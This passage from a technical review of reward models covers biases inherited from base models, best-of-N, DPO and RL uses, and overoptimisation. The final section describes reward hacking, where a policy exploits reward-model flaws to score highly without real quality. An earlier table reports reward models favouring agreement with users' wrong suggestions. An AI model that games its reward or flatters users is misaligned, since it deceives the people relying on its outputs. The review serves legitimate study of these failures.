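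Four of the reward models had Gemma-2 bases and six had Llama-3 bases. The closest comparison is between two GRMs, which keep the word-prediction layer during training. The same developer trained both on the same preference data, but one started from Gemma-2-2B and the other from Llama-3.2-3B. The Gemma-based model scored versions of "love" highest, followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". "Freedom" ranked first for the Llama-based model, and "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked high.

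The contrast is less sharp than the top-ranked words suggest. The Llama-based model ranks "LOVE" fourth, behind three spellings of "freedom". "LOVE" scores 3.25 and the top word scores 3.36, a difference that corresponds to only a 53% probability that the top word is preferred.

Some biases appear whether the base is Llama or Gemma, so the choice of base can't explain them. Both GRMs gave very low scores to words for certain minority groups, including "homosexuals" and "blacks", even though the prompt is harmless. Christian and Kirk's team suspects that the preference data is the cause, since such words may appear mostly in rejected responses.

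The team compared all ten reward models using Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It then tested which features of the reward models predicted similar rankings. In a follow-up paper, Christian and colleagues report that sharing a base model explains 27% of the variance.

This figure does not isolate the base model's effect. Developer, size and RewardBench rank also predicted similarity when the team tested each alone. In a regression with all four, RewardBench rank remained a strong predictor, but the base model no longer met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance (p < 0.10). Base model and rank are hard to separate in this sample because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five on the leaderboard, while all six Llama-based ones ranked between 10th and 20th. The 2025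 results therefore justified further study but were not strong evidence of inheritance.

### Agency and communion

In their follow-up, which appeared in January 2026 and later at ICLR, Christian and colleagues used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One list, the Big Two dictionary, covers agency words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom", which concern individual achievement, and communion words such as "love", "friends" and "family", which concern relationships.

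The team scored 263 of these words with the same ten reward models on 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with varied wording such as "What is the worst thing of all time? Please answer in one word only." For each model and prompt, the team took the median rank of the words in each category.

When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) were between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists would call small to medium. If both groups' values follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

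The reversal matters because a reward model might score "success" highly just because the word is common. The 2025 paper found signs of this, with most of the reward models giving more common words higher scores, even for the "worst thing" prompt. But a preference for common words would raise their rank for both kinds of prompt, so it can't explain a difference that changes direction with the question.

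The team also tested words for five moral foundations, using a dictionary that psychologists developed to study moral language. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

| Words for | Best thing | Worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
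| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |

Of the five foundations, only care shows the reversal. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as answers to both questions, which doesn't show that they value authority more. They may simply score that kind of vocabulary higher. The same applies to Gemma-based models with loyalty and sanctity.

Llama-based reward models favored agency words more than Gemma-based ones did, but both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

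The sample also contains only four Gemma-based models, two of which are versions of the same Skywork model. Three of the four have 27B parameters, while no Llama-based model has more than 8B, so some of the difference could come from size. Using more prompts makes each model's measurement more reliable, but it doesn't fix the small number of models or the imbalance in their sizes.

### The same split in the base models

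If the reward models got these differences from their base models, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues therefore took the 82 nouns from the Big Two list that are single tokens in both vocabularies and looked at the probabilities that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B assign to them as answers to the same prompts.

The instruction-tuned and pretrained checkpoints both showed the same pattern as the reward models. Llama ranked agency words higher for the best thing, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and both differences reversed for the worst thing. Preference data and instruction tuning can't have caused the split in the pretrained checkpoints, because Meta and Google had not yet applied either. The size gap in the reward model sample also can't explain it, since these two models are similar in size.

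What in pretraining caused the split is unknown, since neither company has released its pretraining text.

It is also unclear how a difference in word probabilities affects reward scores. Since the reward head is new, the influence must pass through the rest of the network. The hidden states may already represent how well a word fits as an answer, and preference training may teach the head to use this information. Christian and colleagues did not test any mechanism and called for work on the models' internals.

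### An implicit reward between two models

The team also compared the base models in a way that does not depend on a word list. The team took logarithms of the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective and solved it for the reward. For two language models π₁ and π₂, the reward that would turn the first into the second is

r(x, y) = β · log( π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. An answer has a high implicit reward if the second model gives it a much higher probability than the first. Such a reward exists for any two models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the implicit reward shows which answers one would have to reward in Gemma to make it answer like Llama.

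The plain log-ratio gives too much weight to answers that neither model would produce in practice. If Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and Llama gives it 10⁻¹², the log-ratio is 18.4. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.2 and Llama gives it 0.6, the log-ratio is only 1.10, although this is the difference a user would notice.

Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With p for the first model's probability and q for the second's, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

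MWLR = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

For "Freedom" in the example, this gives 0.4 × 1.10, or 0.44. The code fragment's score is less than a hundred-billionth. If Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.5 and Llama gives it 0.1, the score is 0.3 × (−1.61), or −0.48. It is negative because Gemma is more likely to give this answer. Swapping the two models reverses every sign but doesn't change the size of any score.

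To check the measure, the team trained a copy of Gemma-2-2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". It then used eight candidate measures to compare the copy with the original on prompts outside the training data. The mixture-weighted log-ratio ranked all ten words at the top. A version weighted only by the second model's probability did equally well, but the team preferred a measure that treats the two models symmetrically.

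The team applied the measure to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, scoring all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share rather than a list of words chosen in advance. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark.

The second-highest token on the list is "That", which probably begins a sentence rather than a one-word answer. "Friend" is sixth and "Har" is seventh. If these are the beginnings of "Friendship" and "Harmony", Llama is more likely than Gemma to give some communion answers. A single token can also be the start of several different answers.

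The team repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model with an instruction-tuned Llama-3 model of up to 70B parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing. The comparisons overlap, since they involve only three Gemma models and seven Llama models, and all use the same prompt. But they show that the difference isn't specific to the two smallest models.

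The gap was also wider for larger models, with one exception among the Llama models. These are the scores for three Gemma sizes compared with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Gemma-2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| 9B | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| 27B | 1.29 | −0.64 |

The Llama model is the same in each row, so the rise in the first column means that larger Gemma models give "Freedom" less probability. This may reflect a growing difference in values, or larger models may put more of their probability on their top answer, which would widen the gap even if their ranking of answers stayed the same.

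### What preference training changes

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from the small reward models that Christian and colleagues trained in pairs, one from Gemma-2-2B-it and one from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both models in a pair had the same data and settings, so differences between them can't come from who trained them, the preference data or the training method. One pair of models was trained on Skywork's 77,000 preference pairs, and others on between 13,000 and 106,000 preference pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000. During each run, the researchers saved the model every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive token search.

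During training on Skywork's data, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the first checkpoint. The preference data narrowed the gap over roughly the next 3,000 steps but did not close it, and it stayed about the same until training ended at step 9,578. In the Gemma-based model's ranking, agency words such as "choice" rose, while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model's ranking, "families" and "marriages" rose, while "accuracy" fell.

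The plateau does not prove that the remaining gap is permanent. Training made two passes through the data, and the second began at about step 4,800, so for more than half of the plateau the models were seeing pairs they had already seen. If the learning rate also fell during training, as it usually does, the weights would have changed little late in the run regardless of the data.

New data did help. Models trained on more pairs ended training with a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma, and the team estimates that about 100,000 pairs or more were needed to mitigate it. The source of the data made little difference. The estimate is rough because it appears to rest on one run per setting, and because the models with more data also trained for longer, about 13,000 steps for the largest dataset compared with 1,600 for the smallest. However, the plateau on Skywork's data suggests that extra steps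 alone would not have closed the gap.

The difference is also much clearer in the word lists than in the highest-scoring answers. By the end of training on Skywork's data, the Llama-based model's five highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination" but not "freedom". The Gemma-based model's top tokens were versions of "wonder" and "sonder" (a recent coinage for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own), followed by "Possibility". The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" summarises the base models but does not reliably predict what a particular reward model will rank first.

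Two other results suggest that 100,000 pairs are not always enough to close the gap between reward models built on different base models. In an exploratory test, the team trained reward models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork's data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

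Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between the Gemma and Llama versions of the GRMs, even though the developers had trained these models on a mixture of 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork's data. They suggest that GRM's extra text loss may be the reason, but the comparison can't separate this effect from other differences between the GRMs and the team's own models. An easy test would be to train the same base models on the same data with and without the text loss.

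### Why the differences might persist

Research on ordinary language models may help explain the persistence. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked how a model's stances on value-laden topics change after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these stances, and preference training with widely used datasets then changed them very little. In those datasets, the chosen and rejected responses tend to express similar values. Preference training did change the model's stances when it used artificial pairs with a wide gap in values.

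The same reasoning should apply to reward models, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses. A pair of solutions to a mathematics problem, for example, contains almost no information about freedom or friendship. If this explanation is right, a few thousand pairs that contrast the relevant values might change what a reward model values more than another 100,000 ordinary pairs would. Nobody appears to have tried this with reward models.

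*Value Drifts* also gives a reason not to focus only on pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that the agency and communion split exists before instruction tuning, but instruction tuning could still affect a reward model's other values. Their own reward models all started from instruction-tuned checkpoints.

### Can one-word answers be trusted?

In practice, reward models score paragraphs, so their scores for isolated words may not be informative. Christian and colleagues acknowledge this limit. One of their two replies is that the results held across 54 prompts, compared with three in the earlier paper. But all 54 ask for the best or worst thing in one word, so they test changes in wording more than changes in situation.

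Christian and colleagues also tested longer answers in their 2025 paper. They couldn't score every possible sentence, so they used an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and keeps swapping tokens to raise the score. For the prompt "What is the best thing ever?", one high-scoring result contained the phrase "authentic Love" in an otherwise ungrammatical string. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that the single-word findings extend to longer text. The searches show that "love" still scores well in a longer answer, but they seem to have used only the Gemma-based GRM, so they don't show that a Llama-based model would differ.

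*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), by a co-author of the follow-up, found that scores for isolated words can favor a different dialect from scores for full text. It adapted the method to compare Standard American English with African American Vernacular English and other dialects, using ten reward models built on Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3. As one-word answers, tokens found only in the dialect texts scored higher than tokens found only in the standard ones. When the models scored whole reasoning problems, the standard version scored higher for algorithm problems, while the dialect version scored higher for logic and planning problems.

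The second test is hard to interpret because Elle kept the correct answer the same and changed the dialect of the question. Each comparison is therefore between scores for two different prompts, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not make those scores comparable. The study is still a good reason not to assume that a preference for certain words carries over to full responses. A better test for agency and communion would compare two complete answers to the same request, such as career advice that emphasises independence and career advice that emphasises family.

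The same study found that the dialect gap ran in opposite directions in two Llama-3.1-8B reward models from the Allen Institute for AI, one built on the pretrained checkpoint and the other on the instruction-tuned one. This result has the same problem, but it suggests that a bias present after pretraining does not necessarily persist through later training.

Another objection is that the controlled runs used only two small base models, plus Qwen in the exploratory test. Christian and colleagues reply that the ten existing reward models range from 2B to 27B and that the split appears in the implicit rewards of base models up to 70B. This is reasonable evidence that the split exists in larger models, but it doesn't show how much preference data it would take to remove the split from a larger reward model. The runs also used LoRA, which limits how far the weights can move, and full fine-tuning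 might remove more of the difference.

### From scores to a trained policy

Nobody has measured how these scores affect a policy, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Christian and colleagues write that the bias "manifests in meaningful differences in downstream LLM behavior", but their evidence is the list of highest-scoring tokens, and they did not train a policy with any of the reward models.

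The effect could be small. Most requests have nothing to do with agency or communion, and on those that do, accuracy and clarity may affect the score much more. The effect could also depend on whether the policy and the reward model share a base model. A policy that starts from Llama already tends to answer like Llama, and a Llama-based reward model would reinforce this tendency, while a Gemma-based one would work against it.

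Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, come closest to the missing experiment. They trained eight policies, using every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1), two preference datasets and two methods (DPO and PPO). They gave each policy situations in which honesty and kindness conflict. In one, someone asks how their cake tasted. Given the number of stars a speaker thinks the cake deserves, the policy chooses what that speaker would say. They used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight each policy gave to being informative and to being kind.

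Murthy and colleagues found that the largest changes in values came in the first quarter of preference training, and that the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Christian and colleagues cite this as a parallel to their own results. The findings support the view that values persist from the base model through training. However, Murthy and colleagues varied the policy's base model and used one reward model, ArmoRM, in all their PPO runs, so their results can't show whether a reward model's base affects the policy.

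### Reward models trained on millions of pairs

The Oxford group's largest controlled runs used 106,000 pairs, far fewer than the 26 million used to train Skywork's second generation. Nobody appears to have published results from the agency and communion test on those newer models, and no independent group seems to have repeated it on the older ones. Elle's study included some of the newer models, but its word lists concerned dialect.

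Tests of other biases give some indication of what survives training on so much data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three second-generation Skywork models, two built on Qwen3 and one on Llama-3.1-8B, along with a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In one test, the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model would otherwise judge correctly. The first results column shows how often the reward model then favoured agreeing with the user. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer. The second column shows the correlation between the confidence level that scored best and whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, where 1 is perfect.

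| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Confidence correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| Ai2's model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58% | 0.27 |

The two 8B Skywork models share a training pipeline but behave differently, so the base model still matters after training on 26 million pairs. Training seems to matter more for agreement with the user, where the two Llama-based models differ by 27 percentage points and the two 8B Skywork models differ by seven. For confidence, the two Llama-based models are closer to each other than the two 8B Skywork models are. The base model's influence therefore depends on the trait, and results for flattery or confidence can't be assumed to apply to agency and communion.

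Fein and colleagues did not train policies either. Both missing experiments could be done with models that anyone can download. Running the word lists on Skywork's second-generation Llama and Qwen models would test whether the split persists after training on millions of preference pairs. The Oxford group has also published the checkpoints from its controlled runs, so another team could train two copies of the same policy, one with the Gemma-based reward model and the other with the Llama-based one, and compare the advice they give.

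## Using reward scores in place of human judgments

A developer can use reward scores to pick the best of several finished answers, to label pairs of answers for further training, or as the reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers also study the scores for their own sake. A reward model that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for another.

### Picking the best of several answers

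Suppose a user asks for 15% of 80, and the system uses best-of-N with four samples:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A: "12", with no explanation | 8 |
| B: 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, so the answer is 12 | 12 |
| C: a neat calculation that arrives at 15 | 6 |
| D: a description of percentages, with no answer | −2 |

The user gets B, the highest-scoring response. Only the order of the scores matters, so the user would still get B if it had scored 8.1. But if the reward model had given C a 13 for its neat layout, the user would have received a wrong answer even though two of the four responses were right.

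Sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is good. If the policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, the chance of at least one correct response is 76% with four samples and 99.7% with 16. How much the user benefits depends on how well the reward model identifies the correct responses.

Best-of-N can move the policy's output only so far from where it started. Let u be the share of the policy's possible responses that score below a given one. For that response to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, so selection multiplies its original probability by N · u^(N−1). This factor is never more than N. Averaging its logarithm over the selected responses gives the KL divergence from the original policy:

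KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. It gives 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at N = 4, 1.84 at N = 16, and only 5.93 at N = 1,024. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit.

Frick and colleagues plotted the share of selected answers that were correct as the number of samples, N, rose from 1 to 32. On a coding test, many reward models picked worse answers once N grew large, an early sign of overoptimisation. Liu and colleagues drew the same curves for Skywork's second generation on five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. Every model kept improving as N grew, except the 1.7B version on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two versions built on Llama-3.1-8B improved most. The models' own developers produced these curves. The dataset has only 32 responses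 per prompt, so the curves don't show what happens with hundreds of samples.

The main drawback of best-of-N is the compute it needs at inference. With N = 16, the system has to generate 16 responses for each one it returns, for as long as it is in use. Training the policy on the scores moves most of this compute to a single training run.

### Labelling pairs for direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without running a reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ).

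The reward model is used earlier, to decide which response is better. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) took prompts from UltraFeedback and generated five responses to each with the policy. A reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became the chosen and rejected ones. In the percentage example, this rule would pair B with D.

SimPO itself is a variant of DPO that drops the starting model from the formula. It uses the average log probability per token as the score and asks for a minimum gap γ between the two responses:

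L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ )

Here y_c and y_r are the chosen and rejected responses, and |y| is a response's length in tokens.

Meng and colleagues first labelled their pairs with the ranking model PairRM and later switched to ArmoRM, which is built on Llama-3-8B. Both tests below measure how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for answer length.

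| Policy | Labels from | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 26.0 | 22.3 |
| with DPO | PairRM | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| with DPO | ArmoRM | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| with SimPO | PairRM | 44.7 | 33.8 |
| with SimPO | ArmoRM | 53.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | – | 51.1 | 40.8 |
| with DPO | ArmoRM | 67.8 | 58.9 |
| with SimPO | ArmoRM | 72.4 | 59.1 |

For the Llama policy, changing the labeller added eight or nine points on AlpacaEval 2, more than changing the training method did. The SimPO comparison does not fully isolate the labeller's effect, because the team also changed β and γ when it changed the labeller. The evaluation may also be circular, since ArmoRM learned largely from GPT-4's labels and a GPT-4 model judges both tests. Human votes on Chatbot Arena give some independent support. SimPO training moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th place to 25th there, the highest rank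 of any model under 10B parameters in September 2024.

Despite these gains, the released Llama version fell from 78.5 to 57.4 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 61.7 to 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A Llama version trained with half the learning rate scored 77.0 on GSM8K but only 44.6 on AlpacaEval 2. The released Gemma version lost almost nothing on either GSM8K or MMLU. Meng and colleagues suspect that some underlying difference between the two model families explains this, but they did not identify it.

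Good results with one reward model as the labeller don't guarantee good results with another. Frick and colleagues used nine leading reward models to label DPO pairs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the labels from four of them did not improve the policy. The labels also become less useful during training, because the pairs come from the starting policy and don't cover the new kinds of response it learns to write.

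### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring fresh responses throughout training. The algorithms differ mainly in how they decide whether a score is good for its prompt. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score, and rewards responses that beat the prediction. REINFORCE, in the version that Nvidia used, samples several responses and compares each score with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation:

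A_i = (r_i − μ) / s

A_i is called the advantage. The algorithm makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For the four responses to the percentage question, the average score μ is 6 and the standard deviation s is 5.1:

| Response | Score | REINFORCE advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.7 | 0.39 |
| B | 12 | 8.0 | 1.18 |
| C | 6 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
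| D | −2 | −10.7 | −1.57 |

Comparing responses within a prompt also means that it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point, because adding 100 to all four scores leaves every advantage unchanged. But training does not discourage a wrong response if its score is average for the group, as with C in the table.

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is the best-known policy trained this way with an open reward model. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and used a reward model they had built on the same checkpoint. They compared REINFORCE with PPO, and with DPO trained directly on the human comparisons.

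| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, best version | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The REINFORCE policy beat GPT-4o (79.3) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (79.2) on Arena Hard. Wang and colleagues think PPO did worse because its critic adds bias and instability, but REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per training step. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed.

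The quality of the reward model also mattered. When the team ran PPO with Nvidia's older reward model, built on Llama-3-70B, the Arena Hard score was 49.3, lower than the policy's score before PPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged all three chat tests, and the team acknowledges that it is generally considered weaker than some of the models it judged. The rise to 85.0 therefore shows that the policy learned to write answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly. Whether people also prefer those answers has not been tested.

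Liu and colleagues compared several reward models on two policies. The figures are averages over four chat tests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint | 29.1 | 34.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with Skywork's first-generation 8B Llama model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with Skywork's first-generation Gemma-2-27B model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
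| RL with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| RL with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| Official instruction-tuned version | 40.2 | 51.2 |

The reward models rank in the same order for both policies, and the best one made each policy slightly better than its official instruction-tuned version. The training prompts came from Skywork's own preference pool, which probably favours the second-generation models.

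Skywork's 8B Llama model beat GPT-4o on private human comparisons, but those comparisons tested the reward models, not these policies. Skywork's 1.7B Qwen3 model agreed with people less often than GPT-4o did (71.0% against 74.3%), so it was a worse substitute for human judgments than an ordinary chat model.

Gains with GRPO can be more modest. When Wang and colleagues used GRPO in the *RRC* experiments, their 8B scalar reward model raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by about six points, whether or not the policy reasoned before answering.

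### When the reward model and policy have different origins

Malik and colleagues give the clearest warning against picking a reward model from a leaderboard. They used PPO to train one policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models, on prompts from the Tülu preference data. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

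The table groups the reward models by starting checkpoint and training data. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT or final) | Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 64.8–68.7 | 51.7–53.8 | 59.8–60.4 |
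| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, deliberately poor models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9–72.9 | 55.7–56.4 | 54.5–55.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tülu | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and picked the best answers in best-of-16 sampling. When used as rewards for PPO, however, they improved the starting policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. Reward models built on Tülu and trained on Tülu data improved it by more than five points, even when their benchmark scores were 20 points lower. Among these Tülu models, benchmark scores had little effect on PPO results. The best PPO result, 60.7, came from a model that scored only 55.6 on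 RewardBench 2.

Unfamiliar prompts had a milder effect. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data gave roughly half to three quarters of the usual PPO gain. Their best-of-16 results were also below those of most matched models, so only the Llama-based models were clearly strong in best-of-N and weak in PPO, although Malik and colleagues describe both groups that way.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models persisted with a weaker KL penalty. They advise developers to train their own version from a leading reward model's recipe rather than download it. "Lineage" has a narrow meaning here, since Tülu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and differ only in their later training. It is surprising that this difference alone could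 remove most of the benefit, and the experiment doesn't explain how.

Skywork's results suggest the opposite. Its second-generation Llama reward model worked best for the Qwen2.5 policy, ahead of one built on Qwen3. The first-generation Llama reward model raised the Qwen policy's score by 11.6 points over the pretrained checkpoint, but the Llama policy's by only 2.5. In SimPO, labels from the Llama-based ArmoRM worked very well for a Gemma policy, though DPO and SimPO use only the order of the scores and train on a fixed set of responses.

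Successful training therefore does not require a shared lineage. Malik and colleagues used all three Llama-based reward models in their experiment to train a single policy, so a quirk of that setup could explain the result. The result is still a good reason to run a short training trial before committing to a reward model, particularly one from elsewhere.

### Accurate scores can still teach slowly

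Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that these distances can matter more than accuracy. Their key quantity is the reward variance, the spread of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

Var = E[ (r(x, y) − r̄(x))² ]

Here r̄(x) is the average score for prompt x. Suppose a policy writes a poor, a fair and a good response equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks every pair correctly but gives a variance of only 0.00007. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.8. It wrongly ranks the fair response above the good one, but the variance of its scores is 0.19, about 2,800 times as large.

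The first theorem puts a floor under the training time. If V is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

T ≥ C · V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the policy, the KL penalty and the size of the improvement. In the example, the minimum time for the accurate reward model is about 14 times as long. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score. When the variance is low, the objective is almost flat around the starting policy, and Razin and colleagues show that its slope cannot quickly grow steeper as training proceeds.

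A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that improves true quality arbitrarily slowly compared with another whose accuracy is at most 2/M, where M is the number of possible responses. A reward model has accuracy 2/M if it ranks one response correctly against all the others but orders every other pair backwards. Training with it can still improve the policy if that one response is very good.

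Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the small example, and researchers normally rescale scores before comparing reward models. Rescaling doesn't help if a reward model uses most of its range on text that the policy never writes, such as gibberish, and gives every fluent answer nearly the same score. The variance of a reward model's scores can therefore be high for one policy and low for another. Low variance could partly explain why the Llama-based reward models helped Tülu so little. Anyone with the models could check this by scoring a few hundred of Tülu's responses.

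The theory's comparison between reward models assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, and both theorems assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on language models of up to 8B parameters, using REINFORCE-style training and GRPO, and report the same pattern. In some cases, training on a reward model worked better than training on the true reward because the reward model's scores varied more. But high variance helps only if the scores are broadly right, since training on a reward model that strongly prefers bad answers quickly makes the policy produce them.

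### Reward models as objects of study

Researchers can use an open reward model as a convenient record of what a training process favours. The same text always gets essentially the same score, so they can change one word and attribute any difference in score to that word. With a chatbot, they would have to sample many replies and find a way to judge them.

The *reward-lens* library examines the network's internal activity. Fein and colleagues edited inputs to expose biases, and the Oxford group's exhaustive token search can find preferences that nobody thought to test for. Other researchers study overoptimisation using a large reward model as a simulated "gold" judge, because human labels would cost too much.

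### Where rules, tests and AI judges take over

When a program can check the answer, for instance by running unit tests on code, developers now often use that program instead of a reward model. In the percentage example, a rule that looks for "12" would give A and B full marks and C none, no matter how neat C's working is.

AI judges are most useful when an answer is right or wrong but no simple program can tell. The combined vote of the language models that labelled Skywork's data was about as accurate on average as the 8B Llama reward model, but Liu and colleagues' results show that the two have different strengths:

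| Benchmark | Combined AI judges | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PPE correctness | 89.6 | 83.4 |
| JudgeBench | 87.8 | 80.0 |
| PPE preference | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| RMB | 82.6 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 89.0 | 92.8 |

The judges did better on the two tests built from difficult problems with correct answers, while the reward model did better on the other three, at a small fraction of the cost. On JudgeBench's coding questions, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini judged every pair correctly at its highest effort setting, while the reward model got 78.6%. On knowledge questions, the reward model led 76.6% to 67.5%. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably stronger.

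As Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out, judges that explain their verdicts also suit work where a person makes the final decision, because that person can check the reasons. Scalar reward models remain most useful when open-ended requests, such as those for advice, explanations or creative writing, need a very large number of judgments. Wrong scores are also hardest to notice on these requests.

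## What goes wrong when the scores are optimised

A response can get a high reward score because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it. Selecting for high scores, or training a policy to produce them, favours both kinds. Researchers call it overoptimisation, or reward hacking, when the score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it.

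### Why the highest score is partly error

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about as often as OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another. With best-of-16, the winning score averages 2.5, but the winner's quality averages only 1.25. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind. If quality and error both average zero, the expected quality of a response with score s is

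s · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(error) )

The two variances are equal here, so half of any high score is error, even though the errors cancel out over all responses.

Errors like these make quality rise less than the score, but it still rises. Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose one response in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 although its quality is −3.

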